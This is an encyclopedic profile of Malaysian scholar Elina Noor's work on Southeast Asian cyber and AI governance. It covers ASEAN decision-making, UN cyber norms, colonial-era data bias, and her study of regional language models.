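# Elina Noor on AI and cyber governance from a Southeast Asian perspective

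## Who Elina Noor is and the regional setting of the work

Elina Noor is a Malaysian scholar of security and technology who writes about Southeast Asia's role in setting the rules for cyberspace and AI. Cyber governance usually refers to the understandings governments negotiate about what they may do to one another's computer networks. AI governance covers the laws, technical standards, voluntary guidelines and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. In both fields, Noor asks who writes the rules and how much influence countries have when they neither build the leading systems nor dominate the negotiations.

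Elina Noor is a nonresident scholar in the Asia Program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Elina Noor*, the biography on its website in late November 2026. Nonresident scholars generally write for an institution without working there full time. Older biographies list her as a senior fellow. Noor (2025) used that title in a June newspaper commentary on AI and language, and Noor (2025) used the new one in a December essay on technology cooperation between China and Southeast Asia. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Elina Noor* still lists the old title, along with a distinguished fellowship at the foundation.

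### Career and subjects

Noor first studied law, reading jurisprudence at Oxford and taking a master's degree in public international law at the London School of Economics. She then earned a second master's, in security studies, from Georgetown University. Her legal training is directly relevant to her later work because much of the debate over cyberspace concerns how far existing international law applies to acts its drafters did not foresee.

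Noor's early research was on terrorism. *Elina Noor*, a biography published by the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, mentions work on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre. It also mentions a place on the Brookings Institution's project on US relations with the Islamic world, in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Noor sat on the commission, an independent body, from 2017 to 2019.

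Noor spent most of her career at the Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia, a Kuala Lumpur think tank founded in 1983 that the Malaysian government has long consulted on foreign policy. The institute is unrelated to the armed group with the same initials, which Noor has also studied. By April 2016 she ran its foreign policy and security division, the post she held when The Star published *Malaysia's pragmatic patriot* (2016). *ISIS Focus* (2016), an issue of the institute's magazine on the South China Sea and radicalism, lists her on its editorial board as a director.

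Noor then moved to Honolulu to join the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies (DKI APCSS). The center's news page *APCSS Faculty* lists her as an associate professor by 7 May 2018, with an opinion piece on ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) and cyber issues. The center belongs to the US Department of Defense and teaches officials and officers from many countries. One course in May 2018 brought together twenty-five leaders at the level of vice-ministers, ambassadors and generals. Noor was still there on 1 May 2020, when DKI APCSS announced her journal article "Positioning ASEAN in Cyberspace".

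Within the following two years she joined the Asia Society Policy Institute, another American think tank, as director of political-security affairs and deputy director of its Washington office. She held that post by August 2022, and Carnegie introduced her as a new scholar on 1 March 2023.

In *New Scholar Spotlight*, Noor (2023) briefly explained how her research subjects fit together. While working in Kuala Lumpur, she began to study terrorism as the militant network Jemaah Islamiyah was emerging as a threat in Southeast Asia. After September 2001, the American "war on terror" changed the region's security priorities and divided countries into those "with" and those "against" the United States. Noor spent two decades on terrorism and related topics, while her interests widened to include the South China Sea dispute, the Trans-Pacific Partnership (a trade agreement), China's Belt and Road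 infrastructure programme, and norms and laws for conduct in cyberspace. She acknowledged that these issues are disparate, but wrote that their common thread is "the exercise, projection, and contestation of power". She considered this most visible in technology, which cuts across politics, economics, security and military affairs.

Noor was presenting herself to a new employer's readers and had some reason to make her career look coherent, so it is fair to compare this account with the dated record. The record supports her account of widening interests, though she added subjects more than she replaced them. Edward Elgar's page for *A Handbook of Terrorism and Insurgency in Southeast Asia* lists her among the contributors to that 2007 volume. Her January 2016 commentary on Malaysia's South China Sea policy, which appears under Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *Elina Noor*, opens with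 the confusion in Kuala Lumpur after Chinese naval patrols around James Shoal, 43 nautical miles off the Malaysian state of Sarawak. Cyber norms became prominent in her work from 2017, but she continued to work on terrorism. In August 2019 DKI APCSS reported her on a panel about terrorism after the fall of the Islamic State's "caliphate", and in 2022 she co-authored *Risks, Recruits, and Plots*, a study of the Islamic State in Malaysia, with Jadoon, Jahanbani and colleagues. Some of her work combined terrorism with cyber issues. Asia Media Centre's *Elina Noor* notes her membership of the advisory network to the Christchurch Call, an initiative by governments and technology companies against terrorist content online.

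Almost any topic in international politics involves power, so naming "power" as a common thread may not explain much. The 2023 statement is more informative where Noor narrows the issue to "who determines the parameters of the region's future", which worldviews count in that decision, and how those worldviews take shape. Evidence can bear on parts of this narrower claim. For example, one can look up which governments sat in a negotiation and what they proposed, count how much Thai or Malay text went into a language model, or compare what a government chose with the options that Washington and Beijing offered it.

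The narrower version also separates Noor from much of the writing on the rivalry between the US and China, in which Southeast Asia is mainly something for the two powers to win. In her statement, she accepted that the rivalry could split technology into incompatible blocs and that the region has to manage this risk, but she put as much weight on what happens inside the region. Southeast Asia is very diverse ethnically, religiously, linguistically and politically, and data-driven technologies can, in her words, make the difference "between nation-building and nation-splitting". She also argued that the region's governments should want more from digital technology than growth. Some 700 million people, in what she counted as the world's fifth-largest economy, have a chance to question international rules that others wrote and to help write the next ones.

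Individual governments can realize part of that last hope on their own, though Singapore has more means to do so than Laos. The region acts together through ASEAN, and a reader who does not know how ASEAN reaches decisions will find many of Noor's proposals either too timid or too optimistic.

### How ASEAN works

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok on 8 August 1967. Brunei joined in 1984, Vietnam in 1995, Laos and Myanmar in 1997, Cambodia in 1999 and Timor-Leste on 26 October 2025. ASEAN now has eleven members, so texts from before Timor-Leste joined, including most of Noor's, refer to ten.

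The legal framework is the Charter, which ASEAN (2007) adopted at its fortieth anniversary and which took effect the following year. The supreme body is the Summit, a meeting of heads of state or government. Below it sits a Coordinating Council of foreign ministers, and below that are three Community Councils, one for each "pillar" of ASEAN's work: political-security, economic and socio-cultural. A Secretariat in Jakarta supports them. Its head, the Secretary-General, monitors how far members carry out their agreements and reports on this every year, but cannot give governments orders.

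ASEAN makes decisions by consultation and consensus. In practice, members avoid votes and talk until no government objects strongly enough to block a text. Every member has equal rights under the Charter, so Laos can hold up a decision as effectively as Indonesia can. This protects small states, but it also slows decisions, and common positions tend to settle near what the most reluctant member will accept. Admitting a new member, for example, requires recognition by all members and a consensus at the Summit, so a majority could not have sped up Timor-Leste's entry. ASEAN's *Forging a New Era* (2025) recounts that the country applied in 2011, won agreement in principle in 2022, received a roadmap in 2023 and joined in 2025. Consensus was not the only reason this took fourteen years, since Timor-Leste also had to sign up to ASEAN's legal instruments and prepare to take part in meetings across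 the three pillars.

The other principle outsiders often hear about is non-interference. In Article 2 of the Charter, members agree to stay out of one another's internal affairs and affirm each state's right to be free from outside interference, subversion and coercion. They also commit to the rule of law, good governance and human rights, but the article doesn't rank these against non-interference. Enforcement is weak when these commitments conflict. A serious breach goes to the Summit, where the accused state's leader also has a seat.

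ASEAN members treat surveillance laws and rules on online speech as primarily each government's own business. Regional agreements on technology therefore tend to be voluntary, like the 2024 ASEAN AI Guide, and let each government decide how much to apply. The eleven members include one-party states, an absolute monarchy and several electoral democracies, and governments this different will sign a common text only on these terms. The arrangement can also be read as a failure to govern.

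The three pillars create a more bureaucratic difficulty. Noor argued in 2023 that technology fuses spheres that governments used to keep apart, but ASEAN's structure still separates them. An AI system that screens job applicants in Malay involves trade and digital services, which belong to the economic pillar, and language and culture, which belong to the socio-cultural one. If a military adapts the same underlying model, defence officials in the political-security pillar will want a say. Under the Charter, the Coordinating Council must keep the pillars' policies coherent, and the Summit can tell ministers from different pillars to meet on a shared problem. Both remedies depend on someone raising the issue to that level.

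Often that someone is the chair, a post that passes from one member to another, normally every year. The country that holds it hosts the summits, and its ministers chair the three Community Councils. The chair cannot overrule other members, but it can decide what gets time on the agenda, convene special meetings and lend its own officials to a project. It then has to hand over to a successor with other priorities. Malaysia held the post in 2025. *AI Competition in Southeast Asia*, a commentary Noor wrote for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) in April of that year, discusses what Malaysia's chairmanship could achieve on AI.

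Diplomats in the region also often use the Charter's phrase "ASEAN centrality". It refers to the aim that the association, rather than an outside power, should be the main driving force in its relations with external partners. Noor questions whether ASEAN lives up to this aim in technology, but hopes it will.

### Track two

Diplomats call official negotiation between governments "track one". In "track two" meetings, scholars, retired officials and serving officials acting in a private capacity discuss the same problems without speaking for their states. Because nobody there can commit a government to anything, participants can suggest an idea, or find out how a neighbour would react to it, before a minister has to defend it. These early discussions are especially useful in a grouping where any member can block a proposal and where publicly criticising a neighbour is a breach of etiquette.

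ISIS Malaysia is one of the region's main organisers. Its annual report for 2015 (ISIS Malaysia, 2018) lists among its networks a grouping of ASEAN strategic institutes and separate think-tank networks linking the region with China, with India and with East Asia. The report also describes a workshop the institute held in early 2015 with the cyber policy centre of an Australian institute. ISIS Malaysia's *Focus 21* (2024) includes the Asia-Pacific Roundtable among the forums through which the institute says it has helped regional integration.

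Noor worked inside this system for years. While at the institute, she was secretary of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, which NYSEAN's *Elina Noor* describes as a track-two security network with 21 members. The Asia Media Centre reports that she also took part in an unofficial dialogue between ASEAN, Australia and New Zealand, and worked closely with the Malaysian and other governments. The Council's study groups each take up a single subject, and one dealt with international law and cyberspace. Farlina Said, another analyst associated with ISIS Malaysia, chaired its Malaysian leg, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Farlina Said*.

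Ideas from these meetings reach ASEAN in a few ways. The Charter allows the association to deal formally with outside bodies that support its purposes, and it keeps a list of them. Personal contact is probably the more common route. For example, a researcher who wrote a discussion paper briefs the foreign ministry the following week, or an official who attended a workshop drafts the chair's statement. This influence is real but hard to trace, because participants talk in confidence and ministers seldom credit a think tank for a sentence in a communiqué. The institutes' own accounts of their importance are not neutral evidence of it.

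### What the record consists of

This background explains why most of Noor's writing addresses policymakers and their advisers, and why it takes forms that can support rather different conclusions.

The longest pieces are policy papers and journal articles. APO's *Elina Noor*, a page in an Australian database of policy research, lists two reports that show the range. One assesses Malaysian foreign policy under the Pakatan Harapan coalition, which came to power in 2018, and concludes that greater openness and leadership on human rights abroad would have limited effect without reform at home. The other comes from a project in which two think tanks, the Lowy Institute and the Council on Foreign Relations, brought together nearly two dozen Southeast Asian scholars and policymakers to discuss competition between the United States and China. Papers like the first are long enough for readers to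 check the steps of the argument. The second kind is good evidence of what well-placed people in the region think, but little evidence of what everyone else thinks.

Noor's commentaries are shorter and more frequent than the papers. They show what Noor thought at a given date, and they often state a claim more sharply than a paper would, with less support. In the June 2025 newspaper piece, for example, Noor argued that a model's ability to converse in a local language does not by itself give a community agency, because the data behind the model may carry old biases about that community. This argument combines a factual claim about data with a view about what people ought to want from technology, and a piece of about 800 words has little room to separate the two.

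Interviews and press quotations need the most care. In *AI risks widening divide in ASEAN*, a report for the Chinese state-owned China Daily, Sarmiento (2026) gave Noor two sentences among the views of several economists. Noor said that the region's digital divide makes AI's effect on its economies very hard to measure, and that public discussion leaves out the environmental and social costs of AI investment. The report shows that she holds these views, but the reporter chose which remarks to include and left out any reasoning she gave for them.

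Only one item on AI is an empirical study. It examines the language models that developers have built for Southeast Asia. Its claims rest on features of particular models and datasets, so other researchers can inspect the same systems and dispute the claims on factual grounds.

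## Rules for how states behave in cyberspace and in war

Much of Noor's writing on technology between 2014 and 2020 concerns cyber norms, the shared and usually non-binding expectations about what states should and should not do with digital technology. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, by contrast, is binding law that prohibits UN members from threatening or using force against other states. If one state uses malware to disable another's power station, lawyers can argue about whether that was force, but if it was, the attacker has broken a treaty. Under a non-binding norm against damaging power stations, the victim could object only that the attacker had ignored a standard it had publicly accepted.

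Diplomats also negotiate confidence-building measures, which lower the risk that states misread one another. With a list of emergency contacts, officials in the two countries could phone each other to find out whether the power failure was an attack. But the list does not commit either country to leaving power stations alone. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace likewise wrote in *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019) that governments can set up hotlines and exchange views on military doctrine without putting any norms into practice.

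### The UN forums and the eleven norms

The UN has worked on cyber norms in two main formats. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is small (the one that reported in 2013 had fifteen members), while an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) is open to every UN member state. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six GGEs since 2004 and two OEWGs.

The GGE of 2014–2015 drew up the eleven norms that later diplomacy has mostly worked from, and the General Assembly unanimously affirmed its conclusions in December 2015. In shortened form, states should:

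- cooperate to make digital technology more stable and secure, and to prevent harmful practices;
- consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to establish who was responsible;
- not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
- exchange information and help one another prosecute terrorist and criminal use;
- respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression;
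- not conduct or knowingly support activity, contrary to their obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
- take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain of digital products trustworthy;
- encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly, and share remedies;
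- not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use their own to attack others.

Read literally, the norm on critical infrastructure covers only conduct that international law already forbids, so a government that considers an operation lawful can also claim to have followed the norm.

An OEWG obviously appeals to a small state because it gets a seat. Noor pointed out in *ASEAN Takes a Bold Cybersecurity Step* (The Diplomat, 2018) that Malaysia and Indonesia were the only Southeast Asian countries on any of the five GGEs the UN convened between 2004 and 2017. Malaysia was the only one of ASEAN's then ten members on the group that wrote the eleven norms.

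The Strategist's *Will there be one ASEAN voice on cyber?* (2019) suggested that the Russian-sponsored OEWG might also appeal to many governments because it seemed more receptive to their worries about fake news and "information security", a phrase that can include control over what people read. A small group, however, can go into more technical and legal detail, and a country that wins one of its few seats probably has more influence there than among nearly 200 delegations. An open forum also helps only those governments that can spare officials to follow it for years.

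When the United States proposed a new GGE in 2018 and Russia proposed the first OEWG, most ASEAN members voted for both. Noor noted two years later that Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos had abstained on the American proposal, and that Myanmar had co-sponsored the Russian one. Noor valued the OEWG. According to the EastWest Institute's *Southeast Asia Virtual Meeting Summary*, she said at a meeting in August 2020 that it gave all states a chance to register an interest early in the discussion, but warned that powerful states were already making rules through their actions, whatever the UN discussed.

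States no longer have to choose between forums. The second OEWG adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, and Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes the agreement to create the UN's first permanent mechanism on state behaviour in cyberspace as a major outcome. This Global Mechanism works in five-year cycles, each with two two-year phases followed by a review conference, according to GPD (2026), a digital policy organisation. It held its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, chaired by an ambassador from El Salvador. The agenda, set out in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, covered topics familiar from the OEWG: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with less capacity. Two thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's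 disarmament office.

Every government therefore now has a permanent seat, but governments still have their older disagreement about law. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the July plenary, according to a Russian account, NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

### Noor's case for taking part

Noor's longest discussion of the legal problem is in *Strategic Governance of Cyber Security* (2015). She asked what a state may do when another state attacks the systems it depends on, and left aside ordinary cybercrime. The chapter's newest references date from November 2013, so she probably wrote it before the shorter 2014 piece discussed below.

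The UN Charter forbids the "use of force" without defining it. Noor asked whether only physical harm counts, or whether enough economic loss would too. For example, attackers might flood a power grid's computers with traffic until they fail, and people might die in road accidents when the lights go out. The same attack on banks might lose the country a great deal of money without hurting anyone. Article 51 allows self-defence against an "armed attack", which the Charter also doesn't define. The Charter's drafters had in mind a visible enemy state, but an online attacker may be a private group acting with or without a government's orders. A victim that can't identify its attacker can't act in self-defence, even if the law allows it.

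Noor left these questions open, but she wanted East Asian governments to help settle them because a few Western countries were doing most of the talking. Her main example was the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law of cyber warfare that independent experts, none of them from Asia, drafted for a NATO centre. She expected people to use it as a reference anyway because there was no comprehensive alternative, and that this would give some countries more influence than others over rules that apply to everyone.

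Noor's complaint about East Asia's "deafening" silence was somewhat too broad, since the members of the 2013 GGE she lists in the same chapter include China, Japan and Indonesia. It fits most of Southeast Asia better. More recent evidence supports the general worry. Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* that only 37 states, under a fifth of the UN's membership, have published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace. Khotcholava wrote for UNIDIR, a UN research institute whose board of trustees includes Noor, so the similar conclusion isn't wholly independent of Noor's circle, but anyone can check the count.

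Noor proposed modest remedies. ASEAN and Japan would bring legal experts and policymakers together, look for a common approach to international law in their national strategies, simulate a major cyberattack in joint exercises, and involve companies early. Think tanks would handle issues that officials found too sensitive.

Noor put the case to ASEAN more directly in *Securing ASEAN's Cyber Domain*, a 2014 RSIS commentary that ISIS Malaysia had published first. She found it shocking that a grouping of mostly small states with powerful partners had given so little thought to international law online. Small states have the most to gain from rules, since they can't rely on force. She wanted even the least developed member to take part, "if not in capability, then at least in voice", and called on Malaysia to lead as chair in 2015. She also wanted the region's militaries to take part in the discussion,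 since armed forces use the same cables and software as civilians. She argued that they should at least agree on rules of engagement that comply with international law. ASEAN's defence ministers had no separate working group on cybersecurity at the time. By 2019 the wider forum where they meet outside partners had one, though nothing suggests that her article was the reason.

### ASEAN adopts the norms

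In May 2018, Noor's *ASEAN and Cyber* described the cybersecurity statement that ASEAN leaders had issued in April as a real advance. The leaders presented a secure cyberspace mainly as a route to growth and jobs, but they also endorsed voluntary norms and the application of international law, and told ministers to identify a concrete list of norms. Noor also saw caution in the leaders' emphasis that norms would not be binding and that each state has jurisdiction over the infrastructure on its territory. She thought this was legally sound, but also a sign of old fears about outside interference.

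She was more critical of the omissions. The leaders had not addressed the role of private companies, which run much of cyberspace, and had left open how international law would apply and who would shape the rules. Disagreement over how international law applies had already stopped the 2017 GGE from reaching a result. In the text published by ASEAN (2018), the leaders did recognise the need to stop the association's separate pillars from duplicating one another's work on cyber issues.

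ASEAN ministers adopted a concrete list on 19 September 2018 by endorsing the UN's eleven norms, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *ASEAN Member States Agree to Strengthen Cyber Coordination and Capacity-Building Efforts* (2018). (In her 2020 essay, Noor reverses the order and writes that the leaders confirmed the ministers' decision.) Noor conceded that adopting somebody else's list could look like an easy way out, but she thought it was significant because most of the ten governments had played no part in drafting the norms and had hardly discussed them two years earlier. She gave Singapore much of the credit for its money and its persistence as that year's chair.

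The ministers arguably added little by endorsing the GGE's conclusions as a group, because all ten states had already accepted them in the General Assembly in 2015. Agreement "in principle" also obscures a difficulty that Noor raises, which is what a Southeast Asian country could do if it were struck by something like Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Naming the culprit had so far been a practice of the "have" countries, which had the forensic skill to identify an attacker and the political weight to accuse it publicly.

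### Why spying and preparation for attack are hard to tell apart

In "Positioning ASEAN in Cyberspace", an essay DKI APCSS posted in May 2020, Noor described intrusions that security companies had traced to groups they linked to China. In August 2013, two days before a special meeting of ASEAN and Chinese foreign ministers, somebody planted malicious code in an ASEAN official's internal document for the meeting. Another group targeted countries searching for the missing Malaysian airliner MH370 in 2014. A third had been collecting political, economic and military information in the region since at least 2005 and had barely changed its methods in ten years, presumably because it didn't need to.

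Most governments would call this espionage, which Noor noted international law does not address. She argues for taking it more seriously because it can also help prepare for military action. Armed forces need information before they can act, and she cites US military doctrine, which treats studying the area of a possible operation as direct support for commanders' planning. In the physical world, there is usually a delay between collecting information, analysing it and moving forces, and the movement of forces is hard to hide. An intruder who stays inside a network for years can shorten that delay by collecting far more material, far faster, and keeping it up to date. So a campaign to learn a government's negotiating position on the South China Sea may also supply much of what a navy would want to know before a confrontation there.

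There is also a technical reason, which Noor does not spell out. An intruder who can copy files can often also delete them or shut the system down, so a victim who finds a break-in has to guess its purpose.

This shows that stolen information could be used in an attack, but not that anyone was planning one. A government that treated every intrusion as the start of a war would be more dangerous than one that said nothing. ASEAN and its members did not comment publicly, and Noor offered three explanations besides the usual embarrassment about espionage. First, accusing a state is a political decision, and some ASEAN members had themselves been suspected of similar operations. Second, the law was unsettled. Third, several governments lacked the means to prosecute even a clear offence, so an accusation might bring retaliation without redress.

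### The Global Commission and the public core

Noor also worked on norms directly, as one of the 28 members of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. The commission launched in February 2017 and published its final report in November 2019, according to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace*. The report is a collective work, and Noor's contribution can't be identified from it.

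Its founders wanted to include people left out of the UN's negotiations between governments, because private companies and engineers build, run and often defend the networks. The members included former officials, internet engineers, executives and human rights specialists from 16 countries. But nine of the 28 were American, and only two, Noor and Singapore's Khoo Boon Hui, came from Southeast Asia.

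The commission proposed eight norms to fill gaps in the UN's eleven. States and private actors should not damage the public core of the internet, disrupt the technical infrastructure of elections, tamper with products in ways that could seriously destabilise cyberspace, or hijack the public's devices to build botnets (networks of machines that an attacker controls remotely). Governments should have a transparent procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws they discover, should disclose them by default, and should pass laws to ensure basic cyber hygiene. Companies whose products are critical to the stability of cyberspace should make them reasonably secure and fix flaws promptly. Private actors should not mount offensive operations, even in retaliation for a hack, because they could hit an innocent party, such as a hospital, whose computers the hacker used.

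The commission's public core norm forbids activity that "intentionally and substantially damages the general availability or integrity" of the public core. It also forbids knowingly allowing such activity. The core includes the systems that route data, the naming system that turns a web address into a numerical one, the cryptography that proves a website is genuine, and the cables, software and data centres that support them. The UN norm on critical infrastructure may not cover all this, since many governments take "critical infrastructure" to mean services such as power and banking. Corrupting the naming system for a whole country would clearly breach the commission's norm. Accidental damage would not, because the norm requires intent. Knocking one ministry's server offline would not breach it either, because "general availability" refers to a substantial effect on the general population.

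The commission openly accepted this last limit and said that states that support the norm may still carry out narrower operations. It also acknowledged that its norm on tampering leaves room for targeted interference with a few devices for military espionage. Intrusions like the ones Noor described in 2020 would therefore mostly fall outside both norms. Without these exceptions, states that spy would probably not have considered the norms. At least one government, the Netherlands, proposed protecting the public core, along with election infrastructure, in the first OEWG.

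### Can ASEAN speak with one voice?

Noor wrote in 2020 that the region was "assuredly finding its voice" on responsible state behaviour. The 2018 UN vote is some evidence against a single regional voice, as are the different concerns reflected in the job titles of those who attended that year's ministerial conference. According to The Strategist, Singapore sent its cybersecurity minister, Thailand sent someone responsible for the digital economy, Vietnam for information security and Cambodia for home affairs. EU Cyber Direct's *Cyber diplomacy in Southeast Asia* reports that discussions in the ASEAN Regional Forum had produced no common definition even of cybercrime, and that many members' policies on it focused more on preventing social disruption and controlling disinformation than on technology.

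Noor said ASEAN has its own priorities on threats, which she summarized at a meeting in August 2020 as crime, content, critical information infrastructure and connectivity. She also said that members had to know what they wanted before outside help could be useful, and that each country should decide independently how international law applies instead of simply accepting concepts inherited from colonial rule. Members following that advice would find it hard to agree on a single legal position, at least in the short run.

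The difference over content is sharper. Under one of the eleven norms, states should fully respect freedom of expression. Less than four months after the ministers endorsed it, a Vietnamese law took effect that bans internet users from spreading "anti-state" information. Noor had raised this conflict in 2018, and her answer was that the norms are voluntary and governments have enough "wiggle room" to fit them to their circumstances. This convincingly explains how ten such different governments could sign, but it also means that an outsider can learn little from their signatures about how any of them will treat a critic online.

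The region has moved a little on public attribution since Noor explained its silence. Gatra Priyandita, an analyst of cyber diplomacy, writes in APLN's *After the Checklist* that Singapore is increasingly willing to attribute attacks, though without naming the state responsible. He thinks members' relations with the country most often implicated differ too much for joint condemnation any time soon. He proposes that they start by pooling forensic skills and agreeing on a standard of evidence, practise by attributing attacks to criminal groups, and let willing members go first. This would partly address Noor's third explanation, the lack of capacity. It would do much less to address the first, because better evidence does not make it less risky to accuse a major trading partner.

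ASEAN has been more united on practical work. It finished a checklist for carrying out the eleven norms in late 2024, and it has a cybersecurity cooperation strategy for 2026 to 2030 (ASEAN, 2026). Putting the norms into effect is slower. RSIS (2025), for example, regards the region's online scam centres as a breach of the norm against letting others misuse a state's territory. On this evidence, ASEAN's members can agree on which norms they accept and on training people to apply them, but not yet on who has broken one.

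### Armed conflict, disarmament and military AI

Noor's other work on conflict has been mainly advisory. She served on a board that the International Committee of the Red Cross convened from 2021 to 2023 on digital threats during armed conflict. The board recommended ways for warring parties, other states, technology companies and humanitarian organisations to protect civilians. These recommendations, like the Global Commission's work, are collective and can't be attributed to Noor alone.

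She sits on the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. UNODA's *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) lists her in June 2026 as one of fifteen members, alongside former ministers, diplomats and academics. The director of UNIDIR is an additional member by virtue of his office. According to UNODA, the board advises the Secretary-General on arms limitation and disarmament and acts as UNIDIR's board of trustees. It can make recommendations but does not negotiate treaties.

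Noor does not appear to have published a dedicated paper on military AI or autonomous weapons. The nearest title on her DKI APCSS publication list is "Artificial Intelligence: the case of international cooperation", from January 2020.

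## Data, language and who is represented in AI

Noor's writing on AI is mostly about the data behind it. She asks who collected the data, why, and what a machine learns from it decades later.

### The colonial-data argument

Noor sets out the argument in *Southeast Asia's digital future should be more than replicas of the past*, a South China Morning Post commentary written soon after ASEAN released its AI Guide. She adds to it in her June 2025 commentary in the Taipei Times. Its premises are roughly these:

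- Data are never neutral, because they depend on who produces them, passes them on and reconstructs them.
- Colonial administrators in Southeast Asia used censuses and maps to gather data for distant policymakers. The resulting accounts reduced people to stereotypes, which helped with conquest and later with divide-and-rule policies.
- Many of the colonial categories survive in official documents today.
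- AI trained on such records can carry the old biases forward.

Noor concludes that technical bias correction is not enough.

The second premise has a well-known scholarly background. Isin and Ruppert, who study the politics of data, summarise Benedict Anderson's view that the census, the map and the museum together shaped how colonial states imagined the people and territory they ruled.

For the third, Noor's example is mixed marriages in Malaysia. Officials usually recognise the children of such marriages as belonging to only one ethnicity, which she says misrepresents them for bureaucratic convenience. The example helps to explain her conclusion, because more complete data can't fix a category that doesn't fit. If a ministry used population records to train a system that predicts which pupils need extra help, it could include every child in the country, correct every typing error, and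 check that the system is equally accurate for each ethnic group. A child with a Chinese mother and an Indian father would still appear in only one group, and the fairness check would use the same groups.

Besides accuracy, Noor asks whether people consented to a specific use of their data and who owns the result. She mentions software that masks the accents of customer service workers in the Philippines for their mostly Western clients. The software may work perfectly and bring people jobs, but it treats a Filipino accent as a defect.

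The fourth premise is the weakest. Noor writes only that AI *could* entrench these biases, and names no system in which anyone has traced the effect. Language models learn mainly from ordinary text rather than census tables, so a colonial census would influence a chatbot only indirectly. The 2025 commentary suggests a more plausible route. Colonial administrators read their own ideas into translations of Javanese chronicles, and later readers treated biased European observations as valid history. A model trained on digitised history books could reproduce those biases. Blaming colonial rule alone for the surviving categories also seems too simple, since governments have had decades to change them and presumably have their own reasons for keeping them.

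### Who belongs to the "Global South"

In a January 2021 essay for AsiaGlobal Online, Noor argued that Southeast Asian governments and businesses discussed technology too narrowly, as a matter of growth, labour and trade. She wanted them to also consider who holds power over technology, whose data are missing, and whether countries remain free to choose their suppliers.

In the same essay, she proposed using "Global South" elastically, as a metaphor for oppression caused by capitalism and colonialism. The term would then include marginalised groups in rich countries and exploitation of one southern country by another, for example through exports of surveillance technology. Noor pointed out that Chinese companies, like Western ones before them, now supply satellite navigation, networks and submarine cables. On this definition, switching from American to Chinese suppliers would not protect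 a country from exploitation.

In *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) accept that many of the AI harms they describe may also be prevalent among marginalised communities in Europe or North America. They cite a US healthcare algorithm that reduced the number of Black patients it selected for necessary care by more than half. Since it is not obvious why such harms should be treated as a problem of the Global South, they prefer the term "Global Majority", which they use for communities that have experienced exploitation, racialisation or marginalisation.

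They argue that the difference lies in who can raise the alarm and get a remedy. In one example, Kenyan herders used an American image model to detect malnourished cattle. The model had learned from heavier Western breeds, so it repeatedly misdiagnosed leaner local ones, and the herders didn't know why. Technology companies also tend to keep their responsible-AI teams at headquarters, while regional offices handle sales and operations. Someone with a complaint in Nairobi or Jakarta therefore often reaches a person who can't do anything about it. The difference is probably one of degree, since plenty of Americans can't get an answer from a technology company either.

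The broad definition also covers minorities within Southeast Asian countries, which is awkward for their governments. Indonesia has more than 700 languages. By one assessment, 440 of them are endangered, largely because the national language is displacing them. A government that complains about English-language bias may be putting speakers of its own minority languages at a similar disadvantage.

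### The study of regional language models

Noor's empirical work on representation is *Speaking in Code*, a study she wrote with Binya Kanitroj and published with the Carnegie Endowment in January 2025. Noor and Kanitroj (2025) counted 35 large language models released for Southeast Asia between 2020 and 2024. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam each produced some, and most of the region-wide models came from Singapore. Twenty-one of the 35 appeared in 2024, but the growth rate is unclear because *Speaking in Code* describes that year both as a doubling and as more than a threefold rise on 2023.

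Developers who pretrain a model from scratch teach it language from a very large body of text. This gives them control over the training data, but it is expensive and requires more text than many languages have. They can instead take a base model that a larger company has already trained and fine-tune it on a smaller local dataset. This is far cheaper, but the model retains much of its earlier training. Most of the region's developers chose fine-tuning. Noor and Kanitroj call this a paradox, because the developers were trying to escape the biases of the models they started from.

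They discuss three exceptions: PhoGPT in Vietnam, MaLLaM in Malaysia, and the first version of SEA-LION, a family of models from Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore. Although SEA-LION was built for the region, 64 percent of its training data were in English and 13 percent in Southeast Asian languages, with Chinese and computer code making up the rest. The Southeast Asian share was still larger than in Meta's LLaMA 2, where it was less than 0.5 percent. AI Singapore had cultural motives, but it also wanted to use only non-copyrighted sources, which it could not guarantee with someone else's model.

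According to the study's table, six of the models rely on Meta's LLaMA, five each on Alibaba's Qwen and France's Mistral, and four on SEA-LION. The table overstates dependence somewhat because it counts use of another model's "architecture", meaning its design, as reliance. The annex lists MaLLaM under Mistral, for example, even though its developers pretrained it from scratch on Malaysian text. MaLLaM uses only Mistral's design, while a model fine-tuned from Mistral also inherits what Mistral learned from its training data.

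All five Qwen-based models came out in 2024 and made up about a quarter of that year's new releases. Noor and Kanitroj warn that Qwen may carry views filtered to suit the Chinese government, so developers might have to watch for Chinese as well as Western bias. They attribute this concern to others and did not test Qwen for it.

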